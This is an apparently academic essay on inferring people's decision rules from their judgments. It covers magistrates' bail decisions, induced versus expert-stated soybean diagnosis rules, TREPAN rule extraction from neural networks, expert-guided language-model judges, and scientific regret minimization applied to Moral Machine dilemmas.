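Two rules can fit the same judgments almost equally well and still support different conclusions about the people who made them. In a study of English doctors that the thesis describes, 36 doctors decided whether to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs in 130 hypothetical cases. The matching heuristic fitted 74.1 percent of the decisions on average, and a logistic regression, which weighs and adds cues to predict a yes-or-no outcome, fitted 74.0 percent. But under the heuristic, the doctors appeared to use fewer cues and disagree more with one another than under the regression.

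The thesis also reports an experiment in which 81 magistrates judged hypothetical bail cases described by nine cues. Dhami fitted the models to 27 cases and tested them on seven more. The heuristic and Franklin's rule did about equally well on the first set, matching 74.0 and 73.6 percent of decisions. On the second, the heuristic matched 65.6 percent and Franklin's rule 59.3 percent. For 57 of the 81 magistrates, however, the best-fitting model differed between the two sets. With seven test cases, one decision changes a model's score for a magistrate by 14 percentage points, so the experiment can't establish which rule any particular magistrate followed.

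A more informative test would use cases on which the rules disagree. For example, the prosecution could oppose a defendant's release while facts in the defendant's favor are added one at a time. A magistrate who weighs everything should eventually grant unconditional bail. One who follows the Court A heuristic should not, because no fact further down its list affects the decision once the prosecution has objected. The hypothetical cases included some such disagreements. In one, Franklin's rule gave a total of 2.84, below the threshold of 3.52, and predicted unconditional bail, while the heuristic used only the seriousness of the offense and correctly predicted a punitive decision. Many more such cases per magistrate would be needed to distinguish a rule from an occasional lapse.

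Evidence about how people decide can help distinguish strategies that predict the same choices. Glöckner and Bröder (2011), in *Processing of recognition information and additional cues*, point out that a heuristic of simply choosing the option one recognizes could predict many choices even if nobody used it, because another strategy might happen to make the same predictions. They therefore tested models against choices, confidence and response times together, an approach that Glöckner (2009) had developed for classifying strategies in *Investigating intuitive and deliberate processes statistically*.

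The London observers timed the hearings, and the times don't support the heuristic as a description of how magistrates think. A magistrate following it could stop at the first warning sign but would have to complete every check before granting unconditional bail. If the checks took up much of the hearing, punitive decisions should have been faster, but in both courts they were slower. This isn't strong evidence against the heuristic, because the observers started timing when the case was called and so included the lawyers' arguments, which probably take longer when bail is in dispute.

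The short hearings, which averaged roughly 6.5 to 10 minutes, don't support the heuristic either. The argument that they do assumes that weighing many cues takes busy people much more mental effort than following a simple rule, which *Challenging some common beliefs* (Bröder and Newell, 2008) questions. The magistrates also asked the defendant or the lawyers for information in 59 percent of hearings in Court A and 70 percent in Court B. Many of these questions were routine, such as confirming an address, but some concerned the details of the case or the defendant's community ties, which the Court A checks leave out.

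### The captured policy and the court's norm

Dhami treated Franklin's rule as closer to due process, which requires magistrates to assess the facts and the arguments on both sides for themselves. On that view, the better-fitting rule describes a departure from the standard that binds the court, so it would be a mistake to record it as the court's norm, however accurately it predicts decisions.

The conflict with the law lies more in the cues the rule uses than in its structure. Under the Bail Act, the default is release, and a single exception can be enough to depart from it. A rule that stops at the first serious ground for refusing bail could therefore be lawful. A bench that stops because the police have already been strict is much harder to defend, since it should make its own assessment under the law.

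Magistrates' descriptions of their work are closer to the official standard. One told Dhami that the decision depends on "an enormous weight of balancing information." About half of the magistrates in the two courts returned a questionnaire. They mostly named considerations found in the Act, and none mentioned the police decision. In the experiment with hypothetical cases, the heuristic used a single cue for 61 magistrates, but only 13 of them had ranked that cue most important. The mismatch need not mean poor self-knowledge, as Rakow's point about comparing two reconstructions implies.

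If the police decision sways magistrates but they would reject it as a reason, it is an unendorsed influence. But they might defend some of their deference. Two respondents in Court A named the prosecution's request as important, and two named the previous court's decision. Following an earlier bench's decision keeps the court consistent, and that bench may have heard a full argument for bail. Nobody showed the magistrates the captured rule and asked which parts they accepted.

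The prosecution's request could also be a proxy. A prosecutor might explain that the defendant has threatened a witness, and the bench might impose conditions for that reason. If the observers coded the request but not the threat, the model would attribute the decision to the request. Dhami reports that the earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the cases, which would make deference to them look arbitrary. Yet the thesis found substantial correlations in the same courts between the police decision and the defendant's previous convictions and bail record. Even without any correlation with the coded cues, the request could carry information that the observers had not coded.

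The hypothetical cases deal with part of this problem, because Dhami varied the cues independently and there was no hidden evidence. Some magistrates' decisions still followed the prosecution's request or the police decision. This makes it more likely that earlier decisions have their own influence, though a magistrate could reasonably suspect that a prosecutor who opposes bail knows something the description leaves out. Stating the prosecutor's reasons in full and then varying the request would test whether the request matters beyond the reasons for it.

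Each court may not have a single policy to recover. The magistrates rotated between benches, so Dhami had to pool decisions by many people, as with the magazine's dozen editors. In the experiment, between 5 and 50 percent of magistrates departed from the most common decision, depending on the case.

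## Rules stated by experts, induced from their cases and extracted from neural networks

Dhami had to infer the magistrates' rules from their decisions. The builders of expert systems, programs that give specialist advice and explain it, began in the 1970s by asking specialists for their rules. A computer scientist known as a knowledge engineer interviewed a doctor, a chemist or a plant pathologist and coded the answers as if-then rules. A separate program, the inference engine, applied the rules to each case.

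### The bottleneck

In *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, the AI researcher Donald Michie (1985) wrote that experts were surprisingly confident that they could state their rules. But after nearly ten years of work on expert systems, he thought that at most ten were earning money. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of the field, had called the transfer of knowledge from expert to machine the field's bottleneck. Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh compared tasks and concluded that the more complex the skill, the smaller the share of it that experts could put into words.

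Metfessel and O'Rorke (1990), in *An Overview of Some Recent Machine Learning Research and Applications*, mention tacit knowledge as an obstacle to getting rules from experts, but they also note that experts and engineers often lacked a shared vocabulary, so interviews could go on for months. A rule may be missing from the transcript because it is tacit, meaning the expert can't state it, or only because the engineer never asked the right question.

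Michie also noticed two things experts did well, both of which suggest starting from cases. They had no trouble saying which measurements were relevant, although they tended to list some that later proved redundant. They also trained apprentices mostly by working through a graded series of examples instead of reciting rules.

One way to do that is cognitive task analysis, a family of interview methods associated with the psychologist Gary Klein, in which the interviewer asks the expert about particular cases rather than general principles. The interviewer might show a plant pathologist a diseased soybean plant and ask what they noticed first (a cue), how the plant differs from one with a similar disease (a comparison), and whether the diagnosis would change if the mildew were on the underside of the leaf (a counterfactual). Experts can still make up a plausible answer, as Nisbett and Wilson's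 shoppers did. But an answer about a particular case is easier to check, because the interviewer can later show the expert the altered plant and see what they decide.

### Two sets of rules for soybean disease

The alternative is to collect the expert's decisions and let a program find the rules. *Knowledge acquisition by encoding expert rules versus computer induction from examples* (Michalski and Chilausky, first published in 1980) compared the two approaches on soybean diseases and found that the induced rules did better. Michalski, Davis and colleagues describe both sets of rules, and the expert system they built with them, PLANT/ds, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (1983). The system covered 17 common diseases and described each plant by 41 features that a grower could report without special equipment, such as the month, the rainfall and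 the kind of leaf spots.

For the first set, the researchers wrote down how plant pathologists said they made their diagnoses. Each rule gave 80 percent of the weight to significant conditions and 20 percent to confirmatory ones. For powdery mildew, the significant conditions were a date in August or September, abnormal leaves and mildew on the upper surface of the leaves. The confirmatory conditions were low rainfall and normal or high temperatures. A plant that met all the significant conditions and half of the confirmatory ones scored 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. In the researchers' example, the same plant scored 0.79 for downy mildew, which grows on the underside of the leaf. With the mildew on the underside instead, the score for downy mildew rose to 0.9 and the score for powdery mildew fell just below the cutoff of 0.65.

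For the second set, the researchers gave a learning program a few hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed. Programs of this kind start from one case of a disease and widen its description to cover other cases of the same disease but none of a different one. They then start again from a case not yet covered. This produces a list of alternative descriptions for each disease, and matching any one of them supports the diagnosis. Michalski and colleagues tested both sets on 340 cases.

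| | Pathologists' stated rules | Induced rules |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct diagnosis among those offered | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis offered | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diagnoses offered | 2.9 | 2.64 |

The stated rules were much worse at putting the right disease first, but they almost always included it in a short list. The pathologists had evidently named most of the relevant symptoms, but their rules did not rank the candidate diseases as well. This fits Dawes's view that experts are better at knowing what to look for than at combining what they find.

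The comparison involved different executors as well as different lists of rules. An executor is whatever turns a list of rules or principles into a decision. When a rule contained alternative descriptions, the executor for the stated rules took the highest score among them, while the executor for the induced rules combined the scores so that partial matches added up. The cutoffs also differed, and the researchers had chosen these settings by experiment to suit each list. Ben-David and Mandel (1995) add in *Classification Accuracy* that the learning program had received some prior knowledge from experts, so its rules did not come from the cases alone.

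Michie describes an earlier run of the soybean experiment, from the mid-1970s, with 19 diseases and 307 training cases. On 376 new cases, the rules elicited from the pathologist Barry Jacobsen were 83 percent accurate, while the induced rules misclassified only one case. Jacobsen then worked hard on his rules and raised their accuracy to 93 percent. That improvement suggests that much of the shortfall came from a poor first draft rather than from knowledge he could not express.

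### The experts' tacit rules, or just better ones

Pathologists had diagnosed the cases, so the induced rules' greater accuracy means that they predicted the experts' conclusions better than the experts' own rules did. The program may have recovered what the pathologists knew but could not say. Jacobsen adopted the machine's rules as his reference material, but this is weak evidence that he recognized them as his own. He adopted them after seeing that they were more accurate than his, and a specialist can learn a better method from a machine without having used it before.

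The rules sometimes look unlike anything an expert would have in mind. Purple seed stain discolors the seeds, and one of its two induced descriptions mentions purple seeds. The other requires only normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size. This was presumably enough to separate the disease from the others in the data, but it omits the purple color, the obvious sign by which a pathologist would recognize the disease.

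The pathologists may also have had evidence that the program lacked. Michie calls the diagnoses "confirmed," and confirmation might involve a microscope or a laboratory test, which were deliberately left out of the features. If so, the program's rules would be useful to growers, but some of their conditions would be observable proxies for what the pathologists had responded to.

A rule's accuracy may not show whether the rule or the data is wrong. In *Soybean data explanation*, Bloedorn (1992) passed on a note by Marion Edwards, who had tried and failed to reproduce the published results from the public copy of the data. For phyllosticta leaf spot, the expert's rule required normal or high rainfall, while the induced rule required normal or low rainfall. In the public data, four of the ten test cases had low rainfall and none had high. In another file that Michalski's group sent her, eight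 of 17 cases had high rainfall and none had low. Either the expert or the public data was wrong. Edwards first changed the expert's rule to fit the data, then changed the data to fit the expert's rule. Both times, the expert's rules identified 50 percent of the cases of this disease.

If the rainfall records were wrong, the induced condition was an artifact, and it would still have passed any test on cases with the same error. This worry is realistic, because the public file also recorded 144 plants as having fallen over despite having normal stems. Edwards thought someone had most likely reversed the codes for yes and no.

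Ben-David and Mandel asked students to grade 100 imaginary lecturers, so the only target was each student's own judgment and the question of correct diagnoses did not arise. Every lecturer had scores on four attributes, such as teaching method and attitude toward students. The students then wrote rules to reproduce their own grades, which took most of them over an hour. Only 14 of the 39 who graded the lecturers completed the rules to their satisfaction. For each of the 14, the researchers trained a small neural network on 70 percent of that student's grades and tested it on the rest.

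The networks' average squared error was 0.32 on a five-point scale, against 1.27 for the stated rules, and the network was more accurate for all 14 students. The stated rules did worse than predicting the average grade every time, which would have given an error of about 0.98, since the students' grades had a standard deviation of 0.99. Policy-capturing studies had already found that people have poor insight into how they weigh cues, but these students had only four cues and unlimited time. However, they wrote a single draft and could not test it, and Jacobsen's example suggests that revision might have helped. A plain regression had an average error of 0.53, not significantly different from the networks' error, so a complicated hidden rule isn't needed to explain the result.

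### How TREPAN reads a network

A neural network that predicts the students' grades stores its knowledge in many numerical weights rather than in rules. In the 1990s, researchers developed methods to turn such networks into something people can read. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik presented one of the best known, TREPAN, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996). It produces a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a verdict. TREPAN does not need access to the weights because it treats the network as an oracle, a source that gives a verdict on any case.

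Suppose a network has learned to imitate a magazine's editors from a few recorded features of each article. TREPAN would proceed as follows.

1. It sets aside the editors' decisions and replaces them with the network's verdicts on the same articles. From now on, the tree's task is to match the network.
2. It looks for the question that best separates the articles the network accepts from those it rejects. The question can take the form "at least two of these three," for example that the article quotes several experts, opens with its main claim and runs under 3,000 words. TREPAN builds such questions from the best single condition by adding further conditions as long as they improve the split.
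3. Each answer now leads to a smaller group of articles. When a group has too few articles to choose the next question reliably, TREPAN makes up new cases that fit all the answers so far and queries the network about them. An ordinary tree-building program would have to make do with the few real articles left.
4. It decides where to grow the tree next by multiplying the share of cases that reach each endpoint by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. An endpoint with 40 percent of the cases and 10 percent disagreement (0.04) goes before one with 10 percent of the cases and 30 percent disagreement (0.03).
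5. It stops splitting a group once the network gives nearly all of its cases the same verdict, and stops altogether when the tree reaches a size limit set by the user.

Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, give a general formula for this kind of extraction. Among all the simple models g in some class, such as small trees, the method looks for the one that minimizes

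M(h, g) + λ Ω(g)

Here h is the trained model, M measures how far g departs from h, Ω measures how complex g is, and λ sets how much accuracy in copying h to give up for simplicity. The formula does not include human judgments, so high fidelity to h is of little use if h imitates people poorly.

Suppose the magazine's tree matches the network on 190 of 200 new articles, or 95 percent. The network matches the editors on only 130, perhaps because the editors care about the quality of the reporting, which none of the recorded features captures. If the editors agree with the tree on five of the 10 articles where it differs from the network, and with the network on the other five, the tree also matches the editors on 130 articles, or 65 percent. Someone who saw only the 95 percent figure might easily mistake the tree for the editors' policy.

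The invented cases make this mistake easier to make. TREPAN generates them from the distributions of the individual features, so it can combine values that rarely occur together, such as a 500-word article that quotes 20 experts. A tree can match the network closely on such articles, but the editors may never have judged one like them.

### What makes extracted rules good

A 1995 survey by Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle set out four standards for rules extracted from neural networks.

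| Standard | Question | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Are the rules right about new cases? | Share of verdicts that match the true outcomes, or people's judgments if the network imitates people |
| Fidelity | Do the rules behave like the network? | Share of verdicts that match the network's |
| Consistency | Does retraining the network lead to rules with the same verdicts? | Agreement between the rules from separate training runs |
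| Comprehensibility | Can people follow the rules? | Number of rules and conditions |

Counting conditions is a crude measure of comprehensibility. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, prefer a practical test, in which one model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes applying it to new cases.

Rules could meet all four standards without being anyone's norm, since none involves asking the judges whether they accept the rules. Consistency concerns only the verdicts, so even different lists of rules can meet that standard if their verdicts agree.

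Gorban, Mirkes and Tsaregorodtsev, in *Generation of Explicit Knowledge from Empirical Data*, report that networks with the same initial design often end up with different rules. They prune each network to make it readable, removing inputs, neurons and connections one at a time and retraining it after each removal. In one application, they trained a network on the US presidential elections from 1860 to 1980. It predicted whether the party in power would win, based on 12 yes-or-no questions about the situation before the election. Pruning left only five questions. Four were the same in every run, including whether the party had a serious contest in its primaries and whether the economy had grown by more than 2.1 percent a year. The fifth varied.

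The training data contained only 31 elections, and 12 yes-or-no questions allow 4,096 combinations of answers, so several short lists would be expected to fit. The four stable questions are more likely than the fifth to reflect a real pattern, but every run used the same elections, so the runs could all have picked up the same coincidence. Gorban and colleagues did not regard the variation as a defect. They suggest letting the rule sets compete and having a person assemble another from them by hand. They also leave the user to name what each remaining neuron stands for, so both the assembly and the naming rely on a person's sense of which rules are reasonable.

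Fürnkranz and colleagues call a rule plausible if people are likely to accept it. They showed 390 online workers pairs of machine-generated rules and collected nearly 3,000 judgments of which rule was more plausible. The rules concerned poisonous mushrooms, traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities and film ratings. One rule in each pair was longer, but both applied to a similar number of cases and, except for the film rules, were about equally reliable. The workers showed no preference for shorter rules, and in two of the four domains they leaned toward the longer ones, apparently because extra conditions made a rule more convincing without making it more reliable.

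The content of a rule also affects whether people like it. Among rules that all predicted the quality of life in cities well, participants liked one that said a city was good to live in if many events took place there. They disliked one that relied on the number of companies and of music records made in the city. The second rule looks like a proxy, and participants may be right to reject it as an explanation, but it still predicted well. Fürnkranz and colleagues deliberately chose subjects on which participants could not judge whether a rule was true, so specialists might do better in their own field. When the goal is to recover norms, a person who picks the most sensible of several rule sets may end up with a list of reasons that merely sound good.

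### Expert interviews for automated judges

Interviewing experts has become attractive again because language models can apply standards written in ordinary language, so knowledge engineers no longer have to turn every answer into code. Some researchers also have language models infer the principles from crowd preferences, but *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) starts with experts. Most of the team work at Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, and some also hold posts at Stanford or the University of Washington. They first applied their method to how chatbots handle news and politics.

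In several hundred hours of interviews across several fields, the team showed senior practitioners actual AI outputs and asked about the cues, comparisons and counterfactuals behind their judgments. A small group of internal experts turned the transcripts into editorial standards and revised them until outside experts could apply them consistently. For political neutrality, the group produced a flowchart that starts by classifying the user's request. If someone asks for an argument for one side, a one-sided answer counts as neutral and a refusal does not. If the question rests on a false premise, the answer must correct it without overcorrecting.

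Goldfarb and colleagues had two experts who had not written the standards apply them separately to the same material. They measured the experts' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. After a senior expert had settled any disagreements, they compared the experts' labels with those of an automated judge built on a language model. They scored the judge with F1, which combines the share of the judge's labels that are right with the share of the experts' labels that it finds, and has a maximum of 1. The figures below come from cases the team had held back while developing the judge.

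| Standard | Agreement between experts (alpha) | Judge against experts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source cited | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Source is state-controlled | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The team aimed for an alpha of at least 0.67, which the experts narrowly missed on political lean. The two columns use different scales, so the higher numbers on the right do not mean the judge was more reliable than the experts.

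These checks show that other experts and a language model can follow the standards, but not that the standards describe how experts judged before they had them. Any clear set of instructions can produce high agreement, whether or not it matches what people would otherwise do. A direct test would have experts rate answers without the standards and measure how well the automated judge predicts their ratings.

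Goldfarb and colleagues also had two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, write rubrics for source quality from a short task description and some examples, without expert labels. On a scale where 0 is chance, the expert-guided judge's agreement with the experts on detecting bad sources was 0.79, compared with 0.30 for Codex's version and 0.03 for Claude Code's. Goldfarb and colleagues take the gap as a sign that expert judgment contains tacit distinctions that a model can't easily infer from a task description and examples. But the experts' standards also defined what counted as a bad source. In addition, the team had repeatedly refined the guided judge against expert labels, while the agents got one round of revision without labels. The gap could therefore come from the interviews, the definitions or the labels. Testing an agent with the same labels but no interviews would help separate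 these explanations, and the team plans experiments to isolate what the experts contributed.

The guided judge did less well on whole answers. Its overall scores for the quality of an answer's sources had a correlation of 0.37 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.14 and 0.16 for the unguided versions.

The procedure also produces a single standard even where experts may hold several. When experts disagree for what the team considers good reasons, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that this can erase meaningful ambiguity and that a different panel of equally qualified experts might have produced different labels.

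## Moral principles found by comparing simple models with a neural network

TREPAN replaced people's decisions with a network's outputs because it was meant to describe the network. The same replacement can also help describe people if the network has enough decisions to learn from. A network trained on millions of judgments may predict what people would generally say about a case better than the few answers recorded for that case do. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, turned this idea into a method and used it to look for moral principles.

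### The Moral Machine

The judgments came from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma the car either stays in its lane and kills one group or swerves and kills another. A group has up to five members, drawn from 20 characters that include a girl, an elderly man, a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

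Each session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them came from six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: humans against pets, younger against older people, women against men, fitter against less fit people, higher against lower social status, and a group against the same group with extra members. The thirteenth dilemma combined characters freely. The site also varied which group the car was heading toward, whether a group was in the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally, illegally or without a signal.

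Awad and colleagues estimated how much each factor changed a group's chance of being spared. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters had a 49 percentage point advantage over elderly ones, while keeping the car on course had an advantage of only 6 points over swerving. These averages show little about how factors combine, for example whether crossing illegally counts as heavily against a child as against an adult. Testing every combination is impractical because there are more than 11,000 combinations of three factors alone.

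Agrawal and colleagues looked for the combinations that matter in a subset of 15,226,477 decisions, in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

### Separating signal from noise

Researchers often improve a model by examining the cases where its predictions are furthest from the data. In a very large dataset, however, many of the largest errors are flukes in the data. Let f be the share of people in general who would hit the group on the left, y the share who did so in the data, and g the prediction of a simple model. If y differs from f only by random noise with variance σ², then

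E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

where E means the average over dilemmas. The difference y − g, called the raw residual, therefore mixes the model's real mistakes with noise that no model could predict. Agrawal and colleagues compare the simple model with n, the prediction of a neural network trained on the same kind of data:

E[(n − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + 2E[(f − g)(n − f)] + E[(n − f)²]

The difference n − g is the smoothed residual. The last term is the network's own error, and the middle term depends on how that error relates to the simple model's error. Agrawal and colleagues prefer the smoothed residual when these two terms add up to less than σ². They call the method scientific regret minimization because it penalizes a simple model only for missing what a better model could have predicted.

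Suppose 70 percent of people would hit the left-hand group in a dilemma, and the simple model predicts 40 percent. If the few recorded answers happen to show 95 percent, the raw residual is 55 points. If the network predicts 66 percent, the smoothed residual is 26 points, much closer to the true gap of 30 points.

But if the network also predicts 40 percent, the smoothed residual is zero and the comparison misses the mistake, because it can reveal only what the network has learned and the simple model has not. The condition still holds easily, since the two terms come to 2 × 0.3 × (−0.3) + 0.3² = −0.09 and a variance can't be negative.

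Researchers can't check the condition directly because nobody knows f. Agrawal and colleagues treated it as met once the network predicted new decisions better than the simple model did. An earlier version of the study, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), had found that this took more than about 100,000 decisions. But predicting better than the simple model is a different requirement, because it doesn't show how the network's error compares with the noise.

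### The 649 answers that favored the animals

The largest raw residual shows why the method is useful. A car is heading toward a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive. A dog and three cats are on the other side, and there is no crossing signal. According to the data, 99.4 percent of 649 participants chose to kill the four people. The simple model predicted 11.5 percent, and the network predicted 16.8 percent.

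Agrawal and colleagues found 44 dilemmas similar to this one, with the same kinds of people facing the same number of pets. In those, between 11.3 and 25.5 percent of participants chose to kill the humans. The network's prediction for this dilemma falls within that range, so the recorded answers are probably wrong. A researcher working from the raw residuals would start with this dilemma and might look for a principle that favors cats.

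With 649 independent answers, chance would typically move the result by only one or two percentage points, so "noise" understates the problem. The number of answers is also suspicious, because this exact combination should have come up only about ten times in the subset under the procedure that Awad and colleagues describe for generating dilemmas. A recording error, or a script that kept resubmitting one answer, seems more likely than 649 people making the same odd choice.

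The fault did not spoil the network's predictions because the network had learned from many other dilemmas with people on one side and pets on the other. If all of those dilemmas had shared the fault, the network would have learned it too, and the comparison would have made an artifact look like a real pattern.

### Building up the simple model

The simple model assumes that people give each group a value and tend to save the group with the higher value. The value of a group is

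v = u₁l₁ + … + u₂₀l₂₀ + λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + …

Each l is the number of characters of one type in the group, and u is the worth of one such character. Each p is 1 if a moral principle applies to the group and 0 if it does not, and λ is the weight of that principle. The probability of saving the left-hand group is

P(left) = e^v(left) ÷ (e^v(left) + e^v(right))

The first version to combine characters and principles had two principles, a penalty for a group that the car could spare only by swerving and one for a group crossing illegally. Suppose a car is heading toward a man who is crossing illegally, and a dog is crossing legally in the other lane. With made-up weights of 0.7 for the man, 0.15 for the dog, −0.4 for swerving and −1.0 for crossing illegally, the man's side is worth 0.7 − 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.7 and the dog's side is worth 0.15. The model gives the man a 30 percent chance of being saved.

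The largest smoothed residuals came from dilemmas of this type. In one, the model predicted that 69.9 percent of people would kill the human, and the network predicted 27.2 percent. People chose to do so in 30.1 percent of the 2,541 recorded answers. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that people also apply the principle that humans should be saved over animals. If that principle has a weight of 1.8 in the example, the man's side is worth 1.1 and his chance of being saved rises to 72 percent.

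The researchers repeated the process four times. The table shows how well each version predicted decisions on held-out dilemmas. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case in which the person saved the left-hand group than to a randomly chosen case in which the person did not, so 0.5 is chance.

| Model | What it adds | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters only | A worth for each of 20 characters | 0.719 | 0.779 |
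| Starting model | Penalties for swerving and crossing illegally | 0.756 | 0.814 |
| Round 1 | The six contrasts, such as humans against animals | 0.760 | 0.823 |
| Round 2 | Further contrasts, such as doctors against other people, and finer age groups | 0.764 | 0.825 |
| Round 3 | Combinations of a contrast with the car's direction or the signal | 0.764 | 0.829 |
| Round 4 | Combinations of all three | 0.768 | 0.830 |
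| Neural network | | 0.768 | 0.833 |
| Empirical ceiling | | 0.804 | 0.890 |

The final model matches the network's accuracy and almost matches its AUC. For comparison, Agrawal and colleagues tried a standard statistical method that started with all combinations of two or three inputs and discarded those that did not help. It reached an accuracy of 0.758 and an AUC of 0.819, slightly worse than the first round of the new method.

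The ceiling comes from predicting that each person will answer a dilemma the way most people did. It is probably too high, because the majority answer is calculated from the same answers it is used to predict. If only one person answered a dilemma, the prediction is always right. It is therefore unclear how much predictable behavior the network missed.

The final model also has more than 200 weights, and those for individual characters are very misleading about its predictions when read without the principles. A dog has a weight of 0.333, nearly the same as a man's 0.339 and well above a homeless person's 0.208. But the principle favoring humans over animals adds 1.034 to the human side, so these weights don't mean that people value dogs more than homeless people.

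### Three effects tested on new participants

Agrawal and colleagues chose three patterns from the residuals, registered their predictions in advance, and tested the patterns in experiments. They recruited 2,086 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

In one experiment, participants chose between saving a dog and saving a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. They saved the criminal 63 to 78 percent of the time, depending on the signal and the car's direction, and the other men 79 to 91 percent of the time. The criminal was saved less often in all 18 comparisons, by 9 to 24 percentage points. Agrawal and colleagues call this dehumanization, because their model predicted well only after they stopped applying the humans-against-animals principle to criminals. But most participants still saved the criminal over the dog. A wish to punish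 him could also explain why they saved him less often, and the experiment had no condition that would distinguish punishment from a denial of his humanity. Agrawal and colleagues think the criminal's low worth in the model already accounts for punishment, but that argument depends on the model having the right form.

In another experiment, participants chose between a child and an old person, sometimes with an ordinary adult added to each side. The two adults cancel out in the model's basic sum. They also roughly canceled out in the Moral Machine data, except when the child's side was crossing illegally. In that case, the added adult made people less willing to save the child's side. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children who break the rules but not adults.

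The experiment appears to support this. Three of the four predicted differences were statistically significant, and seven of the eight comparisons predicted to show no difference showed none. But in the supplementary table, the differences are in the opposite direction.

| Side crossing illegally | Car heading toward | Moral Machine: child alone | Moral Machine: child with adult | Experiment: child alone | Experiment: child with adult |
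|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boy | Young side | 64% | 52% | 64% | 71% |
| Boy | Old side | 72% | 60% | 75% | 81% |
| Girl | Young side | 66% | 53% | 65% | 70% |
| Girl | Old side | 72% | 61% | 73% | 81% |

These are the percentages of participants who saved the young side. The table's column headings for the experiment may be swapped. If they are correct, adding an adult made them more willing to save the side with the child, which contradicts the explanation. The significance tests can't settle this because they checked only whether the percentages differed, not which was larger.

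The third experiment concerned crossings without a signal. Participants treated the missing signal as about halfway between a legal and an illegal crossing when the car was heading toward a woman or an athlete, but not when it was heading toward a man or a large person. For example, they saved an adult man in the car's path 14 percent of the time when there was no signal, compared with an average of 25 percent across legal and illegal crossings. All eight predictions in this experiment held. Agrawal and colleagues conjecture that people who already prefer to save the woman assume that the man is probably at fault.

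A little of that gap may come from the way they measured it, though the rest would still need an explanation. If participants saved the man 38 percent of the time when he crossed legally and 12 percent when he crossed illegally, the average would be 25 percent. But under the model's formula for choices, the value halfway between those two cases corresponds to 22 percent.

### How much the method discovered

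The six contrasts added in the first round were the ones Awad and colleagues had used to generate the dilemmas. Neither the participants nor the network had a list of them, so finding them is good evidence that the method can recover structure hidden in the data. It is weaker evidence that people have a separate principle for each contrast. People may treat "old against young" as a special kind of problem partly because the site kept presenting it as one.

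Many of the second round's features were also part of the Moral Machine's design, although Agrawal and colleagues describe them as ones its designers had not explicitly manipulated. The procedure for generating dilemmas already sorted characters into three age groups and three levels of fitness, and it assigned high social value to doctors and pregnant women and low social value to criminals. The interactions found later, such as the one involving children and illegal crossing, are more plausibly discoveries. Even these could only combine information the researchers had recorded, which the network received as 42 inputs. Later researchers instead trained models on defendants' photographs and on moral questions written in free text.

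Agrawal and colleagues also had to turn the residuals into principles themselves. They grouped the dilemmas with the largest residuals by hand and decided what each group had in common. They consider this a safeguard, since a person can reject a feature that makes no psychological sense. But experiments by Fürnkranz and colleagues with machine-generated rules suggest that people also favor rules that merely sound convincing. In a newer study, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), a language model drafted the explanation of people's choices. The researchers then used scientific regret minimization to find cases the draft got wrong, with Centaur, a much larger model of human behavior, as the reference.

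Agrawal and colleagues stopped adding features when the simple model's scores were as close as possible to the network's, so the simple model may copy the network's errors. In two dilemmas about age, 52.3 and 47.6 percent of participants chose to hit the left-hand group, while the network predicted 40.3 and 39.5 percent. Each dilemma had about 5,700 answers, so random error should be less than one percentage point, and the data are almost certainly a better guide than the network. The condition for the method compares averages over all dilemmas and can fail for those that many people answered. It would be safer to use the answers themselves where they are plentiful and agree with those to similar dilemmas, and to use the network otherwise.

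The models also predict an average judgment across everyone who visited the site. Awad and colleagues found three clusters of countries with substantially different preferences, so a principle that fits the pooled data may not describe the people in any one cluster.

### When people can refuse to choose

The experiments show that the features themselves affect people's choices and are not just proxies. But participants in both the game and the experiments had to choose whom to kill. Someone who thought a car should ignore gender still had to pick the man or the woman, and had no way to express that view.

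Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, added an option to treat people equally. When participants had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7 percent chose the women. In a separate group that also had the equal-treatment option, 97.9 percent chose it. In a third study, 89.9 percent preferred a car that considered features of the situation, such as the number of people, over one that also considered age, gender and status.

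The Moral Machine team, in a reply published with Bigman and Gray's paper, pointed out that the equal-treatment option did not mention killing, although the other two options did. Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording in their second study. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and status (84.7 percent), but 53.1 percent now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. The team noted that the new wording reduced support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

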